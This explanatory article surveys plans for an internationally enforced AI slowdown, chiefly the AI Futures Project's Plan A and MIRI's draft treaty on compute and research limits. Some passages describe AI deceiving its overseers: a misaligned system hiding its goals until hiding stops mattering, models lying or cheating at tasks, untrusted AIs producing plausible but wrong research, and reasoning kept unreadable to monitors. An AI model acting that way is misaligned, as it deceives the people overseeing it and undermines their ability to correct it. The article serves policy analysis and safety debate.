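# An internationally enforced AI slowdown: the most ambitious tier of safety plans for short timelines

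## Short timelines and plans sorted by political will

An internationally enforced AI slowdown is a proposed agreement in which the major states, above all the United States and China, limit frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) for a period of years and check each other's compliance. Most advocates start from the forecast that companies may build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, within a few years. Several groups have written plans for that case. The plans differ chiefly in how much they require of governments, and an enforced slowdown requires the most. Its fullest recent statement is *AI 2040*, which the US nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

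### How AI research could speed itself up

Frontier AI progress comes from compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, and from algorithmic progress, better methods that yield more capability from the same compute. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, gave Lawfare a rough guess that ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast, and a hundred times the compute makes it about ten times as fast. Speed would then rise roughly with the square root of compute.

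Research also needs researchers, and AI could automate their work. If AI systems could write the code for an experiment, run it, interpret the result and choose what to try next, any improvement in AI would also speed up the search for the next one. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that would follow if this loop kept accelerating.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a study for the Institute for Progress think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that full automation might only keep the present trend going, because discoveries may get harder to make as the easy ones run out and AI researchers still have to wait for chips. The AI Futures Project expects a much larger effect. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the branch of the scenario in which nobody slows down. In early 2030, AI that automates coding makes software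 research five times faster than today. A superhuman AI researcher raises that to 25 times by the middle of the year, and the speed passes 250 times by the end of it. A year's worth of research at today's speed would take about two weeks at 25 times that speed, and a day and a half at 250 times.

### Why ordinary regulation might come too late

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, from July 2026, Kokotajlo said his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. He relies partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, measured by the time a human would need. Fist and colleagues estimate that this length doubles roughly every seven months for software tasks. Kokotajlo thinks growth has since become faster than exponential, but says METR's test can't settle the matter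 because it has become too easy for the newest models.

His other main trend is revenue. AI that automated the whole economy might earn $40 trillion a year, but when such AI first existed, its maker would be earning much less, perhaps $1 trillion to $4 trillion. If OpenAI's revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach figures like these in the early 2030s. This is the weaker of his two arguments, since a company can also multiply its revenue by selling the same capabilities to more customers.

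Company leaders give similar dates. Fist and colleagues cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wants a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor. Progress is a little slower in a simple METR model, where AI does over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. All these dates are uncertain. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had pushed their forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. *AI 2040* uses 2030 as its default date, which is the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo expects things to go faster.

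The argument about regulation depends on the gap between automated research and superintelligence being short compared with the time it takes to pass a law and put it into effect, not on the exact year. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the world could go from basically normal to superintelligence in a year or two, and that even a nimble government would struggle to respond. If research ran at 25 times its present speed, the field would make 25 years of progress at today's pace while a bill spent one year in a legislature.

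Regulators usually learn from accidents, but Kokotajlo doubts that the worst AI failures would produce any in time. He is concerned about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A capable system that knew its goals differed from its developers' might hide this until hiding no longer mattered. He also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs with different methods, and he thinks those stops would total far more than a few months. *AI 2040* includes an ordinary law, a transparency act that Congress passes in 2027. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the act matters but does not change the race.

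It was unclear how much of this had begun by the summer of 2026. Fist and colleagues found good evidence that AI was taking over more research tasks, but much less evidence that this was speeding up AI progress overall. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a steeper trend with its Mythos models, while those of the research group Epoch AI showed no change as of August. Some people reject the premise that superintelligence is near. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks it probably is, but he accepts that anyone who disagrees should oppose Plan A and everything like it. That seems right, because an enforced slowdown is worth its drawbacks only if AI would otherwise advance quickly.

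### Why rivals find it hard to slow down alone

A small example shows why a developer might not simply stop racing, even if racing is very dangerous. North and South can each slow down or race. Superintelligence is worth 100 to a sole winner, or 50 to each side if they arrive together. Coming second and catastrophe are both worth nothing.

This example assumes a prize worth 100 and a chance of catastrophe of 10 percent if both sides slow down, 30 percent if only one races and 60 percent if both race. If both slow down, they split the prize, so each can expect 90 percent of 50, or 45. If only one races, it can expect 70 and its rival gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and a 40 percent chance that there is anything to win, so each can expect 20. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Each cell lists North's payoff first.

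| | South slows down | South races |
|---|---|---|
| **North slows down** | 45, 45 | 0, 70 |
| **North races** | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

North does better by racing whatever South does. It gets 70 instead of 45 if South slows down, and 20 instead of 0 if South races. The same is true for South, so both race and get 20, although both would get 45 if they slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down doesn't solve it because it doesn't change the payoffs.

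Verification does change them. Suppose South has a probability *d* of noticing that North is cheating early enough to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 20*d* + 70(1 − *d*) to North, which falls below 45 once *d* is greater than one half. In this example, inspectors can make cheating a bad bet without catching every violation, as long as they catch enough of them soon enough.

Beliefs about the danger also matter. If the chance of catastrophe for a lone racer is 60 percent instead of 30, racing against a slow rival is worth only 40, and North would rather slow down, provided South does. It would still race against a racing South, because 20 beats 0. The obstacle in this version is that the two sides lack assurance about each other, and assurance is easier to supply than a change of motive. Kokotajlo's view of the risk is close to this second version. He told 80,000 Hours that under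 current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on the people who build them, whereas nuclear weapons threaten their owners very little. A government that puts the risk at a few percent is in the first version of the game, and it would need much firmer enforcement before it slowed down.

Companies within one country face the same problem, but their government can bind all of them at once. No authority can bind both the United States and China. Kokotajlo estimates the American lead at roughly six months, so the United States could slow down on its own by only a few months and still stay ahead.

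The example assumes that South's speed doesn't depend on North's, which is doubtful. Kokotajlo now argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so rules for American companies would slow both countries. He regrets that nothing important happens in *AI 2040* before the deal with China, and would start with domestic regulation. If he is right, slowing down alone is less damaging than the zero in the table implies, though how much less depends on how far Chinese laboratories could get by themselves.

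### The ladder of plans

*AI 2040* presents the choice as one for the US president in 2029, after an election in which AI was the main issue. The first question is whether to race China through the intelligence explosion. Three of the five plans follow from answering yes, willingly or not:

- Under Plan D, the default, companies automate AI research at close to full speed and the government does little to hold them back.
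- Under Plan C, "burn the lead", American developers give up a few months of their head start for safety, but never enough to let China overtake them.
- Under Plan B, "fight China", the United States also slows the Chinese programme against Beijing's will, by means that range from strict export controls to cyber sabotage and military strikes.

The other two plans need an agreement. Plan A is a verified slowdown in which AI keeps advancing under limits. Plan S is a shutdown in which frontier development stops for a long or open-ended period.

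Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the five plans run from D, the fastest, to S, the slowest. Sorting them by the political will they require gives much the same order. Plan D needs no new decision from anyone. Plan C needs a regulator with some resolve, or at least a leading company willing to give up part of its advantage. Plan B needs a government willing to risk war to gain time, which may take as much resolve as a treaty but only from one government. Plans A and S need two rival governments to want a deal at the same time and to let foreign inspectors see what they are doing. In the scenario's versions of B, C and D, the United States will not let China verify American compliance, China finds that unacceptable, and they reach no deal. These three plans are therefore also what remains when an attempt at a deal fails.

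Greater political will mostly provides more time. Co-author Eli Lifland estimated how long each plan, if begun in early 2029, would leave between AI that automates coding and AI that could seize control from humans. According to Hamamoto, Lifland's median estimates are about one year for Plan D, slightly more for Plan C, two to three years for Plan B and six years for Plan A. Lifland says he has little confidence in the exact figures, but the increase from Plan B to Plan A, which replaces sabotage with agreement, is by far the largest.

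The ladder leaves out some options, as Kokotajlo admits. For example, the United States could slow down on its own and hope that China does the same. Governments can also prepare for a higher rung while on a lower one. Fist and colleagues recommend 23 measures that they think are worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless, including a programme to develop verification technology and talks with China on managing rapid gains in capability. They propose that governments set thresholds for dangerous research in advance and shift resources away from it only if developers cross them.

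### What puts a plan in the top tier

A plan belongs to the top tier if several major states accept binding limits on frontier AI, keep them for years, and can each verify the others' compliance without relying on trust. Plan B does not qualify, even though it involves considerable force, because China never agrees to the limits. A voluntary pause by one company does not qualify either, nor does a purely American law, however strict.

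The slowdown needs to last years because of the safety problem. If a few months were enough to make superintelligence safe, Plan C would do, and nobody would need China's consent. The AI Futures Project wants a deal "between all major world powers", as quoted in Axios' *First look*, but the deal would begin with the United States and China. Countries with major AI programmes or a part in the chip supply chain would join later.

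Verification without trust means that a state could sign an agreement even if it expected the other side to cheat as well as it can. Each government would check chip sales, data centres and what runs inside them instead of relying on the other's word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also assumes that the parties don't trust each other. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of calculations used to train a model and track AI chips to enforce the cap. It would also restrict dangerous research but let people keep using today's safe applications. The draft is much closer to Plan S than to Plan A, and both kinds of plan meet the definition. The AI Futures Project team treats Plan S as a serious proposal that might be better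 than its own.

### History

The first widely known request of this kind was far more modest. In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies did not pause. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. It has one ending in which the race continues and one in which the race slows, but it recommends neither. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. *AI 2040*, published on July 9, 2026, describes in detail how states might carry out a delay of about ten years. Later that month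 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, but they left open what pacing would involve.

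## The case for a verified slowdown that lets AI keep advancing

Plan A is a slowdown that forbids an intelligence explosion but permits new models, many more data centres and an economy that almost doubles every year. The AI Futures Project announced it as "the least bad plan we currently know of" and accepts that events would never follow it exactly.

### The four principles

In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo reduced the plan to four principles:

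- Buy time: AI research advances every year, but at an ordinary pace.
- Make research transparent: AI companies publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centres.
- Spread AI widely: the public, smaller companies and other countries get AI that is close to the best.
- Keep progress reversible: if the deal breaks down, the world returns to roughly the position it was in before.

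Kokotajlo thinks wide access mostly follows from slow, public research, because other companies and countries catch up if nobody can race ahead and everyone can read the leaders' methods. AI companies are automating their own research before most other work. He would prefer the opposite order, because the present one leaves the public far behind the companies in both access and understanding.

The world's stock of AI chips would keep growing during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed, developers could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times the compute they had when they stopped, and the intelligence explosion would be much faster. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. Plan A tries to make the buildup reversible through an arrangement in which each power would destroy its own new data centres if the deal failed, because its rival could otherwise seize them.

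The same concern explains why Plan A relies on more chips for AI progress and holds back algorithmic progress. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, points out that nobody can erase an algorithm from people's memories. Algorithms also leak easily to a covert project, a secret programme that breaks the agreement using hidden chips. However, one reader of the AI Futures Project announcement noted that an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough would have a much larger effect in a world with so many chips.

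### From the deal to the handover

In the scenario, the deal comes in 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. The governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers. Each country also declares where its existing chips are and moves them into data centres that the other country can inspect.

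While they set this up, data centres switch to inference-only operation for about six months in 2029, running existing models for users but training no new ones. Plan A thus begins as a short version of Plan S. A complete halt suits this stage because it is simple to check. Inspectors could enforce it through declarations and site visits, without seeing anyone's algorithms, according to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement by the scenario's authors.

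Training resumes in January 2030, once the governments are confident that they can prevent the theft of finished models. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up, a list of suggestions for further research, says this date is flexible and the governments could stay paused if they were not confident by then. The plan does require them to agree eventually on whether they can prevent theft.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba then train more capable models under a ceiling. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, through a group of states that the plan calls the Consortium. People worldwide can use the resulting models.

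The ceiling on AI capability stops rising in the mid-2030s. By then companies have built top-expert AI, which matches or beats the best human experts but falls short of superintelligence. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an independent review, describes a near-total pause in cognitive gains around 2035. During the pause, AI still spreads through the economy and the number of AIs doubles once or twice a year, but new models are not much more intelligent than old ones.

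The pause lasts until researchers can show that AI systems are trustworthy, which the authors guess might happen around 2040. Governments then hand some of their power to AI. In Alexander's description, the AIs get the final say over a few dangerous things, such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make policy. If someone tried to launch nuclear missiles during a coup, the AI controlling them would refuse. An intelligence explosion begins soon afterwards, but Alexander says the timing is only for the sake of the story. If the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, he would let them wait.

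The plan leaves only about five years, from 2035 to 2040, for safety research with top-expert AIs, though Alexander writes of about ten. The "decade" in most summaries is the length of the whole deal. If five years were too few, the plan would allow the pause to continue indefinitely.

### What the plan allows and forbids

Plan A divides data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres run only approved models and do almost all the work that customers see. R&D data centres can also train models and run experiments. Both governments monitor them closely because an intelligence explosion could start there.

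| Activity | What Plan A allows | What Plan A forbids or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | New models, trained by private companies in R&D data centres | Training anywhere else, training above the current ceiling, and all new training during the 2029 halt |
| Chip supply | Continued production and many new data centres | Sales to unlicensed customers, chips outside inspected sites, and growth beyond an agreed rate |
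| Algorithms | Most research, as long as companies publish it | Methods that American and Chinese regulators consider too dangerous |
| AI that does AI research | Use inside R&D data centres under strict controls | Use elsewhere, and any use that sets off an intelligence explosion |
| Model weights | Public access to frontier models through their developers | Release of the weights of frontier models |

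The plan allows AIs to automate AI research. AIs that write code and run experiments need direct access to research compute, so the transparency plan puts them in its highest risk category. A lower category includes AIs that build robots or chip-making equipment and AIs that do research relevant to engineered pandemics, and operators must log what these AIs do. Most other uses, from chatbots to legal work, face little more than the refusals and misuse filters that companies already apply, with stricter privacy rules for older models than for frontier ones.

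Much of the slowdown would come from limits on research compute. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that with a tenth of the compute for R&D, an intelligence explosion would take six times as long, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. Kokotajlo described a smaller effect to Lawfare, in which ten times the compute makes research three times as fast. The difference may be because fewer chips would also mean fewer AIs doing research.

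Model weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Under the plan, companies would publish their code but not their weights, because stripping the safeguards from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new one from published code. Published weights would also give a covert project an enormous head start. On the scenario's default path, AI goes from top-expert level to superintelligence in only two months.

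### Total research transparency

Plan A's rule of total research transparency would require AI companies to publish how they train models, but not the finished models themselves. Many security proposals for frontier AI instead try to keep research secret. Under Plan A, outsiders could read almost all the code, the documentation and the reasoning that AIs write down while they work. The weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay in a database that no human could read directly.

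Anyone could buy compute inside an R&D data centre and use it on the same terms as the company's own researchers, for example to run tests on a half-trained model. A public database would record everything that went in or came out. The plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte per second, and users would bid for a share of that bandwidth. The cap makes it harder to smuggle out weights, but a thief who had the whole connection could still copy a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, in less than twelve days. The public record and the competition for bandwidth are therefore at least as important.

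The rule is partly meant to remove the reward for finding better algorithms first. A company's main advantage over its competitors today is having methods they lack. If it had to publish a new method immediately, it would have less reason to look for one.

The transparency plan illustrates this with the chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out before they answer. Many researchers think it helps them notice when a model is planning something harmful. Companies still have an incentive to develop models that reason in a form humans can't read, because such models might work better and a competitor might develop them first. Under total transparency, each company could see that no competitor was seriously trying to develop them, and would know that its success would benefit everyone else, so it could choose not to pursue them.

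This incentive is probably weaker than first suggested. A company that publishes a method can still be the first to use it, and many researchers like to publish. On a podcast, an interviewer told co-author Romeo Dean that open publication would recreate academic science inside well-funded companies, which is roughly what DeepMind and early OpenAI had to offer to attract people. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Dean found this compelling and conceded that the "load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation. The field's history supports him, since Google researchers freely published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it.

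It is also unclear whether regulation can slow software progress enough. The AI Futures Project lists this as an open question because nobody knows how much that progress would slow if governments restricted only the large experiments. If it would not slow much, the group says, the plan might need a different measure, such as a limit on total compute.

Co-author Thomas Larsen has since said that Plan A could work with less than total transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a supportive post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls transparency the "beating heart" of the plan because governments would use it to work out what the rules should be. These statements are compatible if the main benefit of transparency is better decisions rather than slower research, and the transparency plan gives better decisions as its chief reason. Without that transparency, a regulator judging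 whether a training method is too dangerous would rely on experts employed by the companies it regulates. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes in a developer's safety arguments, and courts could tell whether a regulator was treating a company fairly.

Transparency would let more algorithms leak. The authors estimate that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. Under "filtered transparency", in which researchers work inside a secure area that releases only approved reports, they estimate 47 percent, since the researchers would still go home with what they had learned. If the researchers could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside, the estimate falls to 14 percent. These are very rough guesses, and the authors say they are not security experts. If the guesses are about right, moderate secrecy achieves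 little, and only extreme secrecy would keep most new ideas from a covert project. The authors accept the leaks because they worry more about poor regulation than about covert projects.

They also warn that companies might avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass them, and that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the rule.

Publication would also fall short of Kokotajlo's goal of letting people know exactly which values companies put into their AIs. In a discussion below the reply to Krier, one of the authors admitted that most of the training data would stay closed. Outsiders could examine it only with the help of AIs, which they would have to trust.

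### Why the authors want progress to continue

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it in a decade on their own. He thinks a few years might be enough with the help of a billion AI researchers that are as good as humans, think a hundred times faster and don't deceive anyone. They would do the equivalent of 100 billion years of one human's research each calendar year, but the real gain would be smaller because they would have to wait for experiments and compute.

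The AIs would also have to help honestly, since a misaligned AI might produce research that looks right but isn't. The plan therefore starts with AIs that nobody fully trusts, uses them to develop more trustworthy ones, and gives those more of the work. This relies on keeping the AIs contained in the meantime, and one author says the pause should come at a lower capability level if containment can't be made strong enough for top-expert AI.

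This is why AI development under Plan A is fast in some years and slow in others. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Anthropic's Mythos models safe. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Larsen replied that the plan is to scale up quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts and "only then pause". Plan A agrees that a pause at the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have been much less useful for safety research. It aims to pause at roughly the highest level that people can still control.

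Kokotajlo also thinks that making AI safe takes extra time, much as making a car safe adds the cost of seat belts and airbags. Safety measures may require more compute or a longer training run, and a developer going at full speed can't spare the compute or the time. He thinks the world would probably solve alignment if it carried out Plan A really well, but he expects that in reality it won't solve the problem in time.

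The other reason to keep AI advancing is that a long stop might fail. Alexander thinks the biggest danger is that the agreement collapses, as several arms control treaties have. The next biggest is a covert project. If a country hid 1.5 percent of its chips, he reports, it would need a little over ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Lastly, as chips and algorithms improve, a university might one day own enough hardware to train a dangerous model, and inspectors could then no longer find every violator. He adds that a delay would leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that AI could help address, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

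All of this suggests that a slowdown should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, but not all of it favours Plan A. Covert projects could use the algorithms that Plan A requires companies to publish. The proposal for Plan A itself says that the choice between Plan A and Plan S depends on how long a deal would last and on how much more capable AIs would help with safety early in the deal. Someone who expects a stable deal, or who thinks top-expert AI would be too dangerous to work with, should prefer Plan S.

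### An economy that speeds up during the slowdown

The slowdown applies to the intelligence of AI systems, not to the economy. In the scenario, GDP grows by about 85 percent in 2032–33, whereas most economists expect growth of about 3 percent a year to continue. AIs take over most office work, and robots then take over most physical work, including making more robots and chips. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs, down from 62 percent in 2027.

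Governments limit even this growth to one doubling per year through a cap-and-trade system for compute, in which they issue a limited number of permits that companies can buy and sell. One reason for the limit is to preserve the balance of power. Alexander calculates that if the American and Chinese economies started out equal and grew by 150 and 100 percent a year, the American economy would be nine times as large after ten years. The fastest growth takes place in special economic zones that all the parties can monitor. The plan also calls for a similar cap on robots but leaves its design open, because robots have no common measure like the calculations per second that regulators can use to compare chips.

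People who lose their jobs live on a citizens' dividend, which is paid to every citizen. Alexander puts it at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices. That is an eightfold rise each year, although the economy can only double. The dividend is tied to the production of compute instead of GDP, but it would still have to come out of the country's income. Paying $1.6 million to each of about 340 million Americans would take more than $500 trillion a year, over 15 times the present US economy.

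Kokotajlo expects most people to feel extremely wealthy, with cheap goods and new homes built by robots. He finds the social effects harder to predict. AIs may think a hundred times faster than people, but customs and politics can change only as fast as people change their minds. He still expects today's political factions to break up and new ideologies to replace many old ones, partly in response to ideas from AIs.

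The economic forecast is the weakest part of the scenario. The authors say they are not economists and describe their model as "relatively scrappy". Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the forecast moves far too quickly from AIs that can perform tasks to robots that can reliably and legally replace almost all workers. The blogger thezvi also finds the numbers too optimistic, but argues that much slower growth would leave the central recommendations intact. That is true of the safety argument, which doesn't depend on GDP, but slower growth would weaken the case Alexander makes to people who dislike slowdowns. He tells them that this one would produce enough wealth to satisfy everyone.

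### Recommendation or forecast?

Readers of *AI 2040* may wonder whether its authors want the economy to double every year or only expect it to. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts of the scenario as a paid consultant, thinks this confusion runs through the whole work. His critique, *Selective Optimism*, describes the scenario as an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a set of recommendations. He argues that readers can't tell which events the authors hope for, which they have no opinion on, and which they dislike but include for realism.

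Ngo's main example is the handover. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the AIs receive power in 2040. Ngo thinks this is much too fast for ordinary people to understand and agree to. The authors might consider this pace ideal or think nothing slower is feasible, but readers can't tell which because the story leaves out both impossible and undesirable events. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* similarly observes that the authors seem careful not to call the handover wise.

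Ngo also worries that a slower path may come to look politically impossible if even people who campaign for AI safety appear to want "five centuries in five years". He advised removing every date after the deal, because the right pace would depend on how safety research went and what citizens voted for.

According to thezvi, Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the scenario's aspirational parts from its realistic ones. Krier made a similar complaint, and the authors replied that they wrote the supplement partly to make this distinction and wish they had kept description and recommendation more separate. They consider the problem unavoidable in a scenario but still prefer scenarios to ordinary policy papers, which they think let writers avoid making any real claim about the future. On the dates, thezvi sides with the authors, arguing that critics would have dismissed a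 plan without dates as too vague to discuss.

Alexander explains that in the scenario, the United States makes only good decisions, while all other countries behave as the authors think they really would. American policy in the scenario is therefore a recommendation, and China's response to it is a forecast. The deal as a whole is not a forecast, since the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 percent.

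The convention doesn't work for the handover. The United States takes part in that decision, so under the convention the handover should be a recommendation, yet according to thezvi the authors would prefer a slower handover too. It makes more sense to treat the order of the steps, and the conditions for moving from one to the next, as the proposal. The dates after 2029 then only illustrate how quickly those conditions might be met.

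## The case for stopping until safety is shown

Plan A works only if people can recognise the most capable AI they can still control, and stop there. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit that shifted its focus from technical research to policy in 2024, thinks nobody knows how to do that. It wants states to halt frontier AI development well below any level that might be dangerous and to resume only when researchers can show that superintelligence would be safe. MIRI thinks this could take decades.

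Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI turned this proposal into a fifteen-article treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They released it in November 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. They describe its numerical limits as best guesses that need further study.

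### The limits on training and chips

The draft measures a training run by its total number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), and sorts new models into three bands:

- A run of up to 10²² FLOP needs no report and no approval.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and takes place under monitoring.
- A run above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.

In the middle band, the developer first reports its code, its training data and the FLOP it expects to use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods from an approved list. During training, regulators can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if the model's abilities or behaviour worry them.

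These limits are far below the frontier. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. Under the draft, nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using the existing ones.

A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't take those copies back, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

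The draft also limits unmonitored clusters to the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. MIRI compares this to what a well-funded university lab might own. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, states would have to place all larger clusters in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Private owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them and use them remotely. Chip production could continue under monitoring, possibly with an annual cap.

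The chip limit supports the training limit by making a secret run very slow. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A run on the scale of GPT-4 would take them at least 20 years. The limit on existing models is the weak point, because the same cluster could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks outside any declared facility.

An example shows how the rules fit together. The FLOP in a training run equal the number of chips times the calculations each performs per second times the run's length in seconds. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second. Ten days is 864,000 seconds.

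| Hypothetical run | Chips and time | Total FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university lab trains a small language model from scratch | 8 H100s for 10 days | 7 × 10²¹ | Permitted |
| A company trains a translation model from scratch | 500 H100s for 10 days | 4 × 10²³ | Monitored |
| The same company gives a large model from 2025 further training | 500 H100s for 10 days | 4 × 10²³ | Banned |

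The company's two runs use the same compute, but the second builds on what the old model learned in its original training. If that training took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the second run could produce a more capable model than any the company could legally train from scratch.

Regulators could exempt activities they consider safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and some of the exempted training runs could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Research on specific applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and industrial automation, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general AI capabilities.

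### Restrictions on research and publication

Limits on compute become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued for five years, a one-week training run on 16 H100s would match one that uses about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. That is close to the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025.

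Regulators could respond by lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters, but to give the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to a fifth of an H100 after four. An ordinary consumer computer has between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, so inspectors would then have to monitor people's homes. A single discovery could also bring that point forward with little warning. The transformer alone cut the FLOP required by a factor of about seven.

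The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training methods that could escape monitoring, and more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. Regulators would divide this work into controlled research, which could continue under supervision, and banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps hundreds of whom are critical to frontier development.

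One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project announcement argued that open publication had produced most of the field's progress, so governments should make advanced AI knowledge secret. Only researchers with security clearance would have access to it. Chinese officials would be constantly present in American laboratories, and American officials in Chinese ones. Plan A does nearly the opposite by requiring companies to publish their methods.

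One of the scenario's authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and developers' safety arguments, though he was open to it if governments were willing and could reduce that harm. Another reader objected that if someone discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn of it and each could use it in secret. The first reader accepted that this would probably end in disaster but thought the delay was still worthwhile.

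The two policies suit different goals. A regulator who keeps raising the ceiling must judge which new methods are safe, and public scrutiny helps with that. A regulator who keeps the ceiling fixed has fewer such judgements to make and more reason to fear leaks. But MIRI's policy can't be absolute. In the same discussion, someone from the AI Futures Project side remarks that alignment probably can't be solved without some algorithmic progress. If so, much safety research under a halt would have to be in the controlled category, and its results might also make AI more capable.

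In the United States, a ban on publication might also violate the First Amendment. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule is constitutional.

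### The argument for a halt

MIRI's case rests on four premises:

1. Developers don't know how to align superintelligence and probably won't learn before someone builds it.
2. A misaligned superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, so nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.
3. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, or at what level of capability it would become dangerous.
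4. Superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.

The first three imply that raising the ceiling step by step is a gamble, because developers might pass the dangerous level before they noticed it. The fourth implies that a halt must cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

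To support the first premise, Scher and colleagues point out that developers don't write an AI's goals as code. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can read the resulting goals from them. Users can still trick current models into breaking their developers' rules, and models sometimes lie or cheat at tasks. This evidence shows that present methods are unreliable, but it doesn't prove that those methods will fail on superintelligence, a claim Scher and colleagues say they don't fully defend.

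They don't need certainty, though, because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms humans at everything. A risk of that size is a strong argument against racing, but it favours a halt over Plan A only if Plan A would leave much more of the risk than a halt would.

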